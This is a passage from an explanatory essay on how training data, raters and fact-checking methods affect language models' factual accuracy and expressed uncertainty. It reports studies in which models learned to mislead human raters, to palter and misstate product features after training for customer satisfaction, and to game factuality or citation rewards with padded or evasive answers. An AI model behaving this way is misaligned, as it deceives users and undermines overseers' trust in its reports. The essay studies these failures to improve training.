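Accuracy improves a lot, especially on biographies, but calibration improves less consistently. On biographies the original model had a slightly better AUROC than CURE and a clearly better ECE (0.124 against 0.189). Liu and Wang attribute this to uniformly low confidence, which suits a model that is often wrong. That could explain the ECE, but a model equally confident in every claim would have an AUROC of only 0.5. The original model's confidence also came from token probabilities and CURE's from stated numbers, and token probabilities may be hard to beat on biographies.

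Liu and Wang also tried to train accuracy and confidence together by adding a Brier term to the reward for true claims. About 95% of the model's confidence figures then exceeded 0.9. As more of its claims became true, high confidence everywhere reduced its reward only slightly. The sampled answers also contained different claims, so differences in reward depended mostly on which claims were true and little on how well the confidence fitted them. The DPO pairs avoid this by holding the claims fixed. The best joint version reached an AUROC of 0.621 on FactBench, against 0.667 for CURE, although their ECEs were close (0.143 and 0.136). *Beyond Binary Rewards* had reported success with a combined reward, but each of its answers had only one confidence figure.

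### What a fact-checker can add

All the successful methods tailor how doubt is expressed to the particular model. A person writing a biography can't do this alone, however careful they are, because the right hedge depends on answers the model hasn't given yet. Training on polished, hedged prose may teach a model many natural ways to express doubt, but there is little reason to expect the model to use them at the right moments.

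Information about which answers are true has to come from outside the model. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. If a model gives Stockholm as Lindqvist's birthplace nine times out of ten, their procedure trains it to call Stockholm "very likely". Only somebody who has checked the register can show that this is a mistake. Rewards based on the Brier score also can't be computed without knowing whether each answer is right.

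Measuring how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy takes relatively few checks. If a model is right 70% of the time when it states a given level of confidence, checking 80 randomly chosen answers at that level will usually give an estimate within 10 percentage points of the true rate. Ten levels would take about 800 checks. The result may not apply to other topics; for example, results from questions about birthplaces may not hold for questions about drug doses.

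Retrieval reduces the mismatch for journalists' hedges too. If the prompt contains two obituaries, one naming Porto and the other Braga, "sources disagree about his birthplace" describes a disagreement in the prompt itself. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies this idea to refusals by basing the choice between an answer and "I don't know" on what the model can answer with retrieved documents in its prompt.

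Checked answers also stay correct longer than hedged sentences do. After another round of training, the model might name Porto eight times out of ten, and "only about a one in four chance" could then be badly wrong. The birthplace the fact-checker established would still be correct, and developers could use it to work out the new hedge.

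## How the expertise of writers and raters affects the result

Hedging a claim correctly depends on someone checking it. AI developers hire journalists and fact-checkers, but published accounts describe much quicker work than, for example, visiting a parish archive.

### What journalists do for AI developers

Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes work on Outlier, a gig platform owned by Scale AI, a data company whose customers include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Eliza Partika, a freelance reporter in California, worked mostly in 30-minute blocks on projects that usually paid $17 to $20 an hour. She read real, anonymised conversations with products such as ChatGPT and Meta AI and rated the answers against a list of criteria. For a cover letter, she checked that it mentioned the experience in the job description and had the right tone. For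 conversations about science or mathematics, she looked up the facts. Carla McCanna, a recent journalism graduate, earned about $35 an hour on the same platform.

Many of the contributors compared the work to "spot checking" a story, with a focus on names, figures and stated facts. One of them, a Philadelphia news reporter, said he didn't have to interview anybody.

In *NewsBench*, a test of AI answers about politics and current events, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) found an average of 11 to 19 checkable claims per answer, depending on the model. A rater who spent a whole 30-minute block on one such answer would have about two minutes per claim, which is enough to look up the date of an election but not to write to an archive and wait for a reply.

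Newsroom fact-checking also involves more people. The fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) described collaborative work with editorial review, and one in Poland said that agreement among colleagues lowers the risk of bias. Some of their organisations publish verdicts of a sentence or more to explain which part of a claim is false, which a rubric score doesn't show.

*Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (Reuters Institute, 2026) describes four freelancers with very different jobs. Khaleda Khan, who worked for xAI, came closest to verification. She traced how the chatbot Grok had arrived at its answers and corrected it when it made up facts, especially about politics, crime and news. Darius Osborne labelled AI-generated videos for Meta and felt he was using no journalism skills. Bisma Farooq was paid per task to anonymise images and flag incorrect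 language. Bettina Blass wrote the rules an editing tool uses to turn press releases into news articles. Khan and Osborne earned more than they had from journalism, while the other two usually earned less.

These reports describe only seven people's work in any detail, so they can't show how common each kind of task is. They do show that a developer's claim to have hired journalists is weak evidence of how much anyone verified. A Scale AI spokesperson told Nieman Lab that journalists make great contributors "largely because of their writing and text comprehension skills", which are the skills most likely to improve a model's style.

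### Experts as writers

The best-known case of experts writing examples for a model comes from medicine. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), Google researchers adapted Flan-PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters, to answer patients' questions. According to the paper's 2022 preprint, five clinicians wrote example answers and discarded those they thought unsuitable, leaving 40. The researchers tuned the model on these 40 answers with a method that adjusts very few parameters, and called the result Med-PaLM.

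Other clinicians wrote answers to 140 new questions. A panel of nine clinicians then judged these answers and both models' answers without knowing the source of each. The figures are percentages of answers.

| Clinicians' judgment | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Leaves out important information | 47.6 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
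| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |

Forty answers can't contain much medical knowledge, so most of the improvement must have come from knowledge the model already had. A panel of clinicians also judged that far more answers agreed with the scientific consensus, which a change in tone alone could hardly explain.

But the model did not learn to avoid errors from the examples. Its error rate rose from 16.1% to 18.7%, a difference of about four answers that could be chance, whereas Med-PaLM made errors in about 26 answers and the clinicians in about 2. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM had learned to write in more detail, which reduces omissions but leaves more room for mistakes. A model that copies experts' thoroughness may not be able to back up the detail as they can.

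A separate panel of five laypeople judged 80.3% of Med-PaLM's answers helpful, compared with 60.6% of Flan-PaLM's. If the developers had relied on that panel alone, they would have seen a large improvement and no sign of the errors. But the two panels answered different questions, so the results can't show how many errors the laypeople would have found if asked to look for them.

The experiment also doesn't show that the examples had to come from clinicians, because it didn't compare them with 40 answers written by medical students, careful laypeople or other models. Any set of complete, well-organised answers might have produced much of the gain.

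Expertise is hard to separate from care because experts usually take more care. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) comes close to separating them in the narrow task of marking errors in translations. The researchers gave a model example annotations in its prompt and measured how well it found errors, using F1, a score that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. With no examples, the model scored 39.3. Annotations from a public translation competition lowered the score to 37.0, and those by a single expert left it about the same. The score improved consistently only with annotations that several experts had discussed until they agreed. This is suggestive evidence at most, because the sets of annotations covered different translations and the model saw them only in its prompt. If the result also applies to training, review by a second expert could matter more than the first expert's credentials.

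Comparisons from general fine-tuning don't separate the writers' expertise from how much of the text the model already knew. In the FLAME experiments and those by Wu and colleagues, training on human-written answers made a model's biographies less accurate. This could happen even if the writers were careful, because a conscientious expert will look up more facts than a careless one and so include more that the model doesn't know.

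A fair test would have experts, laypeople and a model answer the same requests at the same length. The experts and laypeople would get the same pay, time and access to archives. Researchers would then measure how many of the facts in the answers a base model could already reproduce, and train a separate copy of it on each set of answers. No published study seems to have done this.

### What raters miss

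Rating at least partly avoids the problem of unfamiliar facts because the model writes the answers. But raters have to notice when an answer is wrong, and confident wording makes that harder.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious, authoritative, simple or complex. Crowd workers then marked each answer for seven kinds of error. The instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts. To estimate the true error rates, the three researchers carefully checked a sample of about 300 answers themselves. These are the percentages of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

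| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Even if every answer the crowd marked really contained an error, the crowd caught only about one in five of the faulty answers in the models' normal style and at most one in eleven of the faulty authoritative answers. The researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious answers, partly because these were shorter, but the crowd reported the most errors in them.

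The sample had only about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Neither weakness plausibly explains the much larger gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

The researchers were not specialists in product specifications or sloe gin, one of the recipes in the study, so the gap probably comes more from care than from expertise. Crowd workers earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes reading two answers and looking for seven kinds of error in each.

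Hosking and colleagues also asked other crowd workers for a single quality score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered this score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68. Raters reported factual errors more often in the human-written reference texts than in any model's answers (8.3%, against 4.2% to 6.9%), even though the reference texts included professional news summaries.

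Raters who work with words for a living can also be persuaded by a bad argument. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, recruited 35 people, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Each saw a question with two possible answers, a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the answer a model had chosen, with its argument for that choice. They had three minutes, too little time to read the passage properly, and earned twice as much if they judged the answer correctly.

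Before the model's preference training, raters accepted 41.0% of its wrong answers. They accepted 65.1% after it was trained against a reward model built from human judgments of arguments for answers. The model's accuracy barely changed, but the model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. With a reward model built from ordinary users' preferences, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

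Three to five people with unlimited time to read the same passages established the correct answer to each question in this test, which suggests that the time limit caused many of the raters' errors. Raters probably need the extra time, but it wasn't enough here, because the people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit either and the language model still learned to mislead.

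### How far fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers take longer and know where to look. If they agree with each other, their judgments should make a better training signal than a crowd's.

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, had three professionals research 207 news articles that Facebook's software had selected as likely to need checking. All three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49.3% of the articles, and two of the three agreed on another 42.0%. Their more detailed accuracy ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, and at 0.56 for political articles.

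The researchers also asked 1,128 laypeople to rate the articles from the headline and opening sentence alone. When the raters knew who had published the article, the average rating from eight laypeople correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating. With 22 laypeople, the correlation reached 0.66, which is higher than the correlation between individual fact-checkers.

That comparison makes the crowd look slightly better than it is, because an average of three fact-checkers is steadier than any one of them. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with each other, that person's ratings would correlate at about 0.72 with the average. The result also depends on the subject. Many people have some idea whether a headline about a vaccine is plausible, but averaging a thousand laypeople's guesses about where a Portuguese engineer was born won't produce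 the answer.

Studies of published fact-checks find more agreement on simple verdicts than on matters of degree:

- *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact, two American organisations, had checked. They gave 69.6% of them identical ratings. The researchers attributed all but one of the differences to causes such as different rating scales, slightly different claims or later evidence. The verdicts weren't always independent, since PolitiFact cited Snopes in at least one case.
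- Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared how the *Washington Post* and PolitiFact had judged statements by Donald Trump. They agreed almost completely on whether a statement was true, but only moderately on how deceptive it was.
- Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared the same two outlets and found much less agreement in the middle of the scale, on ratings such as "Half True", than on obvious truths and falsehoods.

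Claims from AI answers seem to be harder to judge. Wilde and colleagues asked specialists with fact-checking experience whether available evidence supported individual claims. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.47 on the claims used to develop the guidelines and 0.39 on about 300 new ones. In the same project, alpha was 0.83 for classifying types of source.

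Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two fact-checkers can find the same government statements and still disagree about whether those governments count as "most states".

Specialists also miss errors and ambiguities. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the specialists had accepted and an automated judge had marked as false. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or had identified a real ambiguity. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. These were disputed cases, so the 60% is not the specialists' overall error rate.

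Expert checking is therefore most reliable for claims like Lindqvist's birthplace, where the register either lists Uppsala or doesn't. One expert's verdict on how influential her research was depends partly on what that expert counts as influential, so a developer would need several experts or a more precise rule.

### From a rater's mistake to a model's habit

Preference training can turn a moderate weakness in raters into nearly constant behavior in the model. Suppose the model sometimes invents a birthplace for the engineer and sometimes answers that it has no reliable information. Raters who see both answers choose the invented one 70% of the time because it looks more useful. The reward model's loss is then lowest when it scores the invented answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the other.

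Developers next train the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. If $\beta$ is the weight of that penalty, the best possible model under this objective satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{invent})}{\pi^*(\text{admit})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{invent})}{\pi_0(\text{admit})}\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage and $\pi^*$ the one after it. DPO aims for the same result. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, the last factor is about 4,800. A model that invented a birthplace in 10% of its attempts would end up doing so in 99.8%. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, but it moves in that direction.

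Hiring more raters doesn't help if they all share a liking for confident prose, because averaging can't remove it. A thousand such raters would only measure the 70% more precisely. Random mistakes do much less harm. If raters preferred the honest admission 90% of the time and a fifth of their votes were then recorded backwards, the admission would still win 74% of the comparisons. Averaging many people's ratings removes random mistakes, which is why Allen and colleagues' laypeople did well.

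*REALM* (2026) estimates how expert each annotator is and gives the better ones more influence during SFT. According to the paper, most developers take a majority vote and discard the record of who gave which answer. The method is cheap because it needs no set of verified answers, but without them, annotators who all make the same mistake could look like experts.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured what happens when the judge can't check the facts at all. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, which is speech that shows no regard for whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues studied a shopping assistant that could see a table of product features, while the customer could not. The customer might want a television with 8K resolution, and the table might list the cheapest one as having it, as lacking it, or not mention it. This is how often the assistant,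 built on Llama 3 8B, told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after training for customer satisfaction:

| Information in the table | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To summarise how closely the assistant's claims followed the table, the researchers used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). With three possible table entries, three possible claims and $n$ answers,

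$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{2n}}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts depart from those one would expect if claims and facts were unrelated. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Multiple-choice questions put to the model suggested that it had not become much more confused about the products. It had mostly stopped reporting what the table said.

The models came from the group's earlier paper, *RLHS* (2025), in which a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, rather than a human, played the customer and chose between conversations. The experiment therefore shows what rewarding satisfaction can do when the judge lacks the facts, but not how often human raters would make the same choices.

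The earlier paper also tested a remedy. When the simulated customer found out whether the product met its needs before giving a rating, training made the assistant more truthful and its customers better off. The same model gave the ratings in both versions, so the improvement came from access to information, not greater skill. For Partika and her colleagues, this suggests that being able to look up the answer may matter more than a journalism degree.

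Raters who can check individual claims can still be misled. After training for satisfaction, the most harmful tactic was paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A fact-checker who verified each sentence would find nothing wrong. Paltering was associated with a drop in the customer's outcome of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after it, on a scale from −1 to 1. These figures are less certain than the ones about product features, because an automated judge identified the paltering, and the human raters used to check that judge agreed with one another only slightly better than chance.

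### Writing new answers or correcting the model's

These findings are relevant to a developer who has the budget for a hundred fact-checkers and is deciding whether to have them write biographies or check and correct those the model generates.

One argument for having experts correct a model's drafts, rather than write the text themselves, is that most of a draft is text the model can already produce. Experiments with automatic checks suggest that removing unsupported claims from such text makes a model more accurate. But a fact-checker who replaces Stockholm with Uppsala still adds a fact unfamiliar to the model, just as an expert writing from scratch would.

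OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Some physicians wrote answers from scratch, and their answers scored lowest. Others could start from answers by OpenAI's models. They improved on the answers of 2024 models but not on those of models released in April 2025. Models have become much stronger since, so physicians would probably find it even harder today to improve a whole answer by these criteria.

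That result is about the answers themselves, and nobody trained models on them to see which made better training data. The criteria also favour long answers, because they give credit for covering the expected points, and they are less suited to catching an invented detail that no physician thought to list. Med-PaLM's answers came close to the clinicians' on consensus and completeness but contained many more errors, so an expert may need to remove a good deal from an answer even when its coverage is nearly complete.

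Experts who correct a model's text may overlook its errors because they read the model's version first. An editor who reads a fluent paragraph about an engineer may check the dates and miss that one of the bridges it describes never existed. Experts who write from the sources don't face that risk, and they can also demonstrate things the model rarely does, such as explaining why two obituaries disagree.

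On present evidence, experts with access to sources probably improve a model's truthfulness more by finding false claims in its answers than by writing new answers, at least on subjects its earlier training partly covered. The evidence doesn't support the same conclusion for quick ratings of overall quality, where confident wording can outweigh an error. To settle this, researchers would have to give the same fact-checkers equal time for checking answers and for writing them, then compare the models trained on the results.

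Experts can also write the rules that other people and programs apply, as Blass did for her editing tool. In the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI companies have a news problem* (2024), Anika Collier Navaroli, a former policy official at Twitter, argued that AI companies should give trained journalists real authority over policies on which news sources to trust. In NewsBench, agreement between raters rose from 0.74 to 0.82 when experts refined the written guidelines for classifying sources, which is a small piece of evidence that such rules help. A clear rule about what counts as a source can affect every training example that raters judge by it, whereas correcting a biography improves one.

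## How the steps of journalistic verification can become training signals

A corrected biography contains the results of a fact-check but almost none of the work behind them. Fact-checkers also produce notes, queries and rejected wordings. A developer could train a model on those records, or have a program run some of the same checks on the model's statements and reward the model for those that pass.

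### What a magazine fact-checker does

Suppose a magazine plans to print the sentence "Karin Lindqvist was born in Stockholm in 1951 and won a national science prize." Ideally the checker receives the draft with the writer's notes on where each detail came from, then works through it like this:

1. Mark every checkable statement. Here there are three: the city, the year and the prize.
2. Trace each one to a source. The writer's notes cite a newspaper profile that contains all three. The checker looks for something closer to the event and finds the parish register, which gives Uppsala and 1951.
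3. Contact people. The academy that awards the prize has no record of her. Her daughter remembers a medal, but not who gave it.
4. Query the writer. The checker asks what else supports Stockholm and the prize, and the writer has only the profile.
5. Correct, attribute or cut. The checker changes the city, keeps the year and cuts the prize. A report to the editor gives the reason for each change, the source and a replacement of about the same length. The checker also records which changes the editor accepts.

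McIntosh (2025), in *Trust is a fragile plant*, describes verification at *The New Yorker*, which has about thirty fact-checkers. They contact everyone a story mentions unless there is a good reason not to. They ask what each statement is based on, which might be years of study or a half-remembered book. Some statements then stand as written, while others need an "according to" or a conflicting account beside them. Checkers usually cut what nobody can verify. Helfand (2025), in *Vaunted*, an article about the department, admits submitting that article with 79 errors and says that being checked by one particular checker takes perhaps a dozen hours on the phone.

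Most journalism gets much less checking. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, newsrooms more commonly leave reporters to check their own stories. Wudan Yan, who runs a fact-checking agency, calls this double-checking. In Armstrong (2026), *What does it mean to fact-check a story?*, Yan argues that real fact-checking needs a second person, as in scientific peer review.

Researchers have measured newspaper errors since 1936 by asking people with first-hand knowledge of a story what it got wrong. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl report that these people found factual errors in 48% of American newspaper stories, 52% of Italian ones and 60% of Swiss ones. Stray reproduces a table that gives 61% for the largest American study, from 2005, but Porlezza and Russ-Mohl say this figure includes subjective errors. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung (2006) cautions that people in a story are often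 too close to it to judge its accuracy well, so all these rates may be somewhat high. A single mistake is also enough for a story to be counted as flawed, so the rates don't mean that half of what newspapers print is false.

A large checking department doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Der Spiegel*, the German news magazine, had dozens of people in its research department when it disclosed in 2018 that its star reporter Claas Relotius had fabricated many stories. A checker who compares a story with the writer's notes can catch a wrong date, but not an interview that was invented along with the notes. Contacting the people in the story is more likely to expose the fabrication.

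Readers see almost none of this work. As McIntosh says, an elegant fix can make the effort behind it invisible. When the magazine prints "Karin Lindqvist was born in Uppsala in 1951", a model trained on that sentence can't learn from it that a newspaper had the city wrong or that a prize was cut from the text.

Published corrections cover only a small share of errors. In Slate's account of the American research, people reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, and newspapers ran corrections for 23 of those stories. Anyone who wants to train a model on corrections would therefore need the checkers' own files.

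### From checking steps to training data

Each step suggests a way to train a model, but researchers have tested some much more than others:

| Checking step | Input | What the model learns to produce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each claim | A request | Answers whose claims pass an automatic check | Tested |
| Trace claims to sources | A question and documents | An answer that cites a passage for each claim | Tested |
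| Judge the source | A pretraining document labelled with its origin | The text of the document | Tested for website addresses, not for a "fact-checked" label |
| Query the writer | A draft and the writer's notes | The checker's questions and next steps | Proposal |
| Correct, attribute or cut | A draft and the checker's findings | The revised text | Tested for cuts and softer wording chosen by programs; a proposal for fact-checkers' corrections |

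### Rewarding claims that pass a check

In 2023, Tian and colleagues turned claim checking into preference training. Professional fact-checkers had needed about nine minutes per biography in the FActScore study, and 505 biographies had cost about $2,000, so the team used programs instead:

1. Llama writes ten short biographies of each of 296 people.
2. Programs compute each biography's FActScore, with the person's Wikipedia article as the source.
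3. The researchers pair each biography with every other one about the same person, which gives up to 45 pairs, and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred.
4. They train the model on these pairs with DPO.

In biographies of 59 new people, Llama 2 7B averaged 12.2 correct and 5.2 incorrect claims after supervised fine-tuning, and 17.1 correct and 2.0 incorrect after DPO. A second version used no reference text. It turned each claim into a question, had a model answer 20 times, and took the share of the most common answer as the score. Errors fell almost as far, to 2.1, but correct claims also fell slightly, to 11.3.

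People hired to check answers against Wikipedia confirmed the improvement for the older Llama 1 model, whose accuracy rose from 58% to 85%. Rewarding accuracy also made the writing plainer and sometimes clumsier. GPT-4 judged the new answers less conversational in 77.5% of 40 comparisons, and one biography gave accurate facts in an unnatural order.

DPO in this form uses answers collected once, before training. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and a program scores each one. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the average for the same request. This targets the mistakes the model currently makes, but it also gives the model many chances to exploit flaws in the scoring.

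Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran into such a flaw at Meta. When they asked an early model who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney, claimed that details of his work were not readily available, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. Nearly everything in the answer was true, and hardly any of it was about Wildes. Their remedy was a reward with three parts:

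$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu w$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ the number that web search supports. The last term, $w$, is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and overall quality count. The extra 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. An answer with a single supported claim earns 0.5 from the first term, while an answer with nine claims, all supported, earns 0.9.

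With only the first term, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but the judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding the reward for detail raised the share to 74.5% and increased the number of supported claims, but the preference rate dropped to 36.9% because the model padded its answers with general facts. The main version therefore uses the first and third terms. Its share of supported claims was 68.1%, and the judge preferred its answers 54.4% of the time.

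The team's DPO model was almost exactly as accurate, at 67.8%, but the judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. Comparing the two methods on accuracy alone would have missed this difference.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter and simpler reward. An answer earns 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved web pages, and 0 if it finds any. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, an answer with ten claims will be free of errors 35% of the time, and one with twenty only 12%. Adding a claim can lower this reward but never raise it. A separate penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the answers from shrinking. When the researchers made that penalty too weak, the answers became short and uninformative.

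The rows in the table aren't comparable with each other because the three methods used different models and tests. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness, using a language model to judge the answers.

| Method | Share of claims that are true | True claims per answer | False claims per answer | Abstention | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama 2 7B, biographies | 70.1% → 89.5% | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 | No figure | No figure; less conversational |
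| Meta's reward, Llama 3.1 8B, six tests | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 22.1 → 10.8 | No figure | Preferred to the original 54.4% of the time |
| All-or-nothing reward, Qwen3 8B, biographies | 23.8% → 54.2% | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 | About 8% → 55% on short questions | 54.7 → 53.9 on AlpacaEval |

With the all-or-nothing reward, biographies became less than half as long but lost almost no true claims. Out of every 100 short questions, the original Qwen model answered about 20 correctly and 71 incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. After training, it answered 18 correctly and 27 incorrectly, and abstained on 55. When the researchers told both versions to guess, the two were about equally accurate, so training hadn't erased the answers.

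In the same study, the researchers also had the model write eight answers to each request and fine-tuned it on the most accurate one. Across two tests of long answers, this reduced the rate of false claims only from 61.9% to 60.9%, while the all-or-nothing reward reduced it to 37.5%. The best of eight answers can still contain many errors, and SFT trains the model to reproduce them. That may be why deleting individual false claims, as in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, worked so much better. Rewarding answers for general quality, as judged by a language model, raised the rate of false claims to 65.4%.

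However, the gains from reinforcement learning may depend on the setup. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) reran both 2025 rewards to compare them with their own method. Their score combines the share of claims that are true with the number of true claims. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward, but Qwen3 8B barely changed, going from 65.6 to 65.2 with Meta's type of reward and to 65.8 with the all-or-nothing one. A model that keeps its true claims and drops false ones should gain clearly on this score, so the Qwen result conflicts with the original study. Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, which could explain part of the conflict.

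The two rewards also fall short of a magazine's standard in different ways. The all-or-nothing reward checks only for contradictions, so if no web page mentions where the Portuguese engineer was born, "born in Porto" passes. Meta's reward requires support, but an incorrect newspaper profile can count as support. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces live searches with a checklist of facts prepared in advance and a model trained to judge truthfulness. It bases the reward on knowledge the base model can express and the researchers have verified.

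Human fact-checkers could in principle supply the rewards. Meta's run used about 4,000 requests with four answers each. At roughly $4 per answer, as in the FActScore study, checking all 16,000 would cost about $64,000, which a large developer could afford. Speed is the bigger obstacle, because the model writes the answers during training and they can't be checked in advance. Meta's automatic checker takes less than five seconds per answer, while the fact-checkers in the FActScore study took nine minutes, even though they were only comparing biographies with Wikipedia.

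### Teaching a model to cite

Journalists trace a claim to its source, and a model can be trained to do something similar. The model gets a question and a way to find documents, and it learns to give an answer with the passages that support it.

OpenAI's WebGPT, from 2021, learned from people who demonstrated how to search the web, collect quotations and write an answer with references, and from others who compared the model's answers. Raters preferred the best version's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. DeepMind's GopherCite, from 2022, backed its answers with word-for-word quotations. Raters found its answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on one set of factual questions, and 90% of the time when the model declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest.

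Citations make a rater's job easier, because comparing a sentence with a quotation is much quicker than finding out whether the sentence is true. But the comparison only shows whether the quotation supports the sentence. In an example from the GopherCite paper, the model was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The quotation was real and supported the answer, but the answer was false.

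Ordinary journalism can mislead a model in the same way. If the newspaper profile says that Lindqvist was born in Stockholm, a model that repeats this and links to the profile has cited it accurately, even if the profile is wrong. A second newspaper may have copied the first, in which case citing both adds no evidence. A source can also be accurate but out of date, or about another person with the same name. Checking a citation only shows whether the passage supports the sentence, so a fact-checker also has to ask how the person who wrote the passage could have known.

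A program can use ratings of news outlets to help with the second question. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) took its ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and acknowledges two weaknesses. Any bias in the ratings passes into the system, and each outlet has one fixed rating even though its reliability may vary by topic and over time. Ratings also cover only the sources someone has chosen to rate, so they may not help a program rank the parish register above the profile.

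*Cite Pretrain* (2025) has the more ambitious goal of getting a model to name its sources from memory, without retrieving any documents. These citations would show where a fact came from, but the model can also invent them. Tian and colleagues mention an earlier finding that GPT-3.5, when asked who wrote a given study, was wrong more often than not.

Rewarding a model merely for including references is even worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal model with a reward for surface features of its answers. The answers became longer, with more citations and jargon, and stopped committing to a conclusion. The paper proves that refusing to commit is the best strategy under any reward of this kind that doesn't penalise abstention. So a developer who rewards citations without checking the sources can train a model to look like an expert while making it less useful than before.

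### Labelling sources in pretraining

A fact-checker trusts a register more than a profile partly because of where each comes from. Pretraining usually omits the source, so a model is trained on a joke, a biography and an advertisement as equivalent text. Developers could restore this information by labeling each document with its source.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, did this with website addresses. For the first 90% of pretraining, each document began with its domain, such as en.wikipedia.org. The loss counted only the document's own words, so the model learned to use the address without learning to predict it. The last 10% of pretraining omitted the addresses to prepare the model for ordinary prompts.

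A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. It scored 38.5 on *TruthfulQA*, compared with 35.2 without addresses. This is weak evidence of greater truthfulness, because training the ordinary model on more text also raised its score, to 37.8, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

The addresses also gave users some control. The model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Scrambled addresses also worked in training, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels mainly help by grouping documents from the same source. The model can benefit from this grouping without learning that a site is reliable, although choosing an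 address for the prompt looks a little like choosing a truthful persona.

A "fact-checked" label would be closer to a quality score, and quality scores have done less well. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several labels and found that only web addresses made pretraining faster, while scores for educational quality made no noticeable difference. But educational quality isn't accuracy, and nobody seems to have tried a label for whether a professional checked the text. Labels can also do harm. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt.

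A small fine-tuning experiment provides the best evidence that a model can learn which sources to believe. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) gave historical figures meaningless aliases. A typical training statement began with one of two random tags and said that "xyz" stood for Cleopatra. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers in the training data, while those with the second never did.

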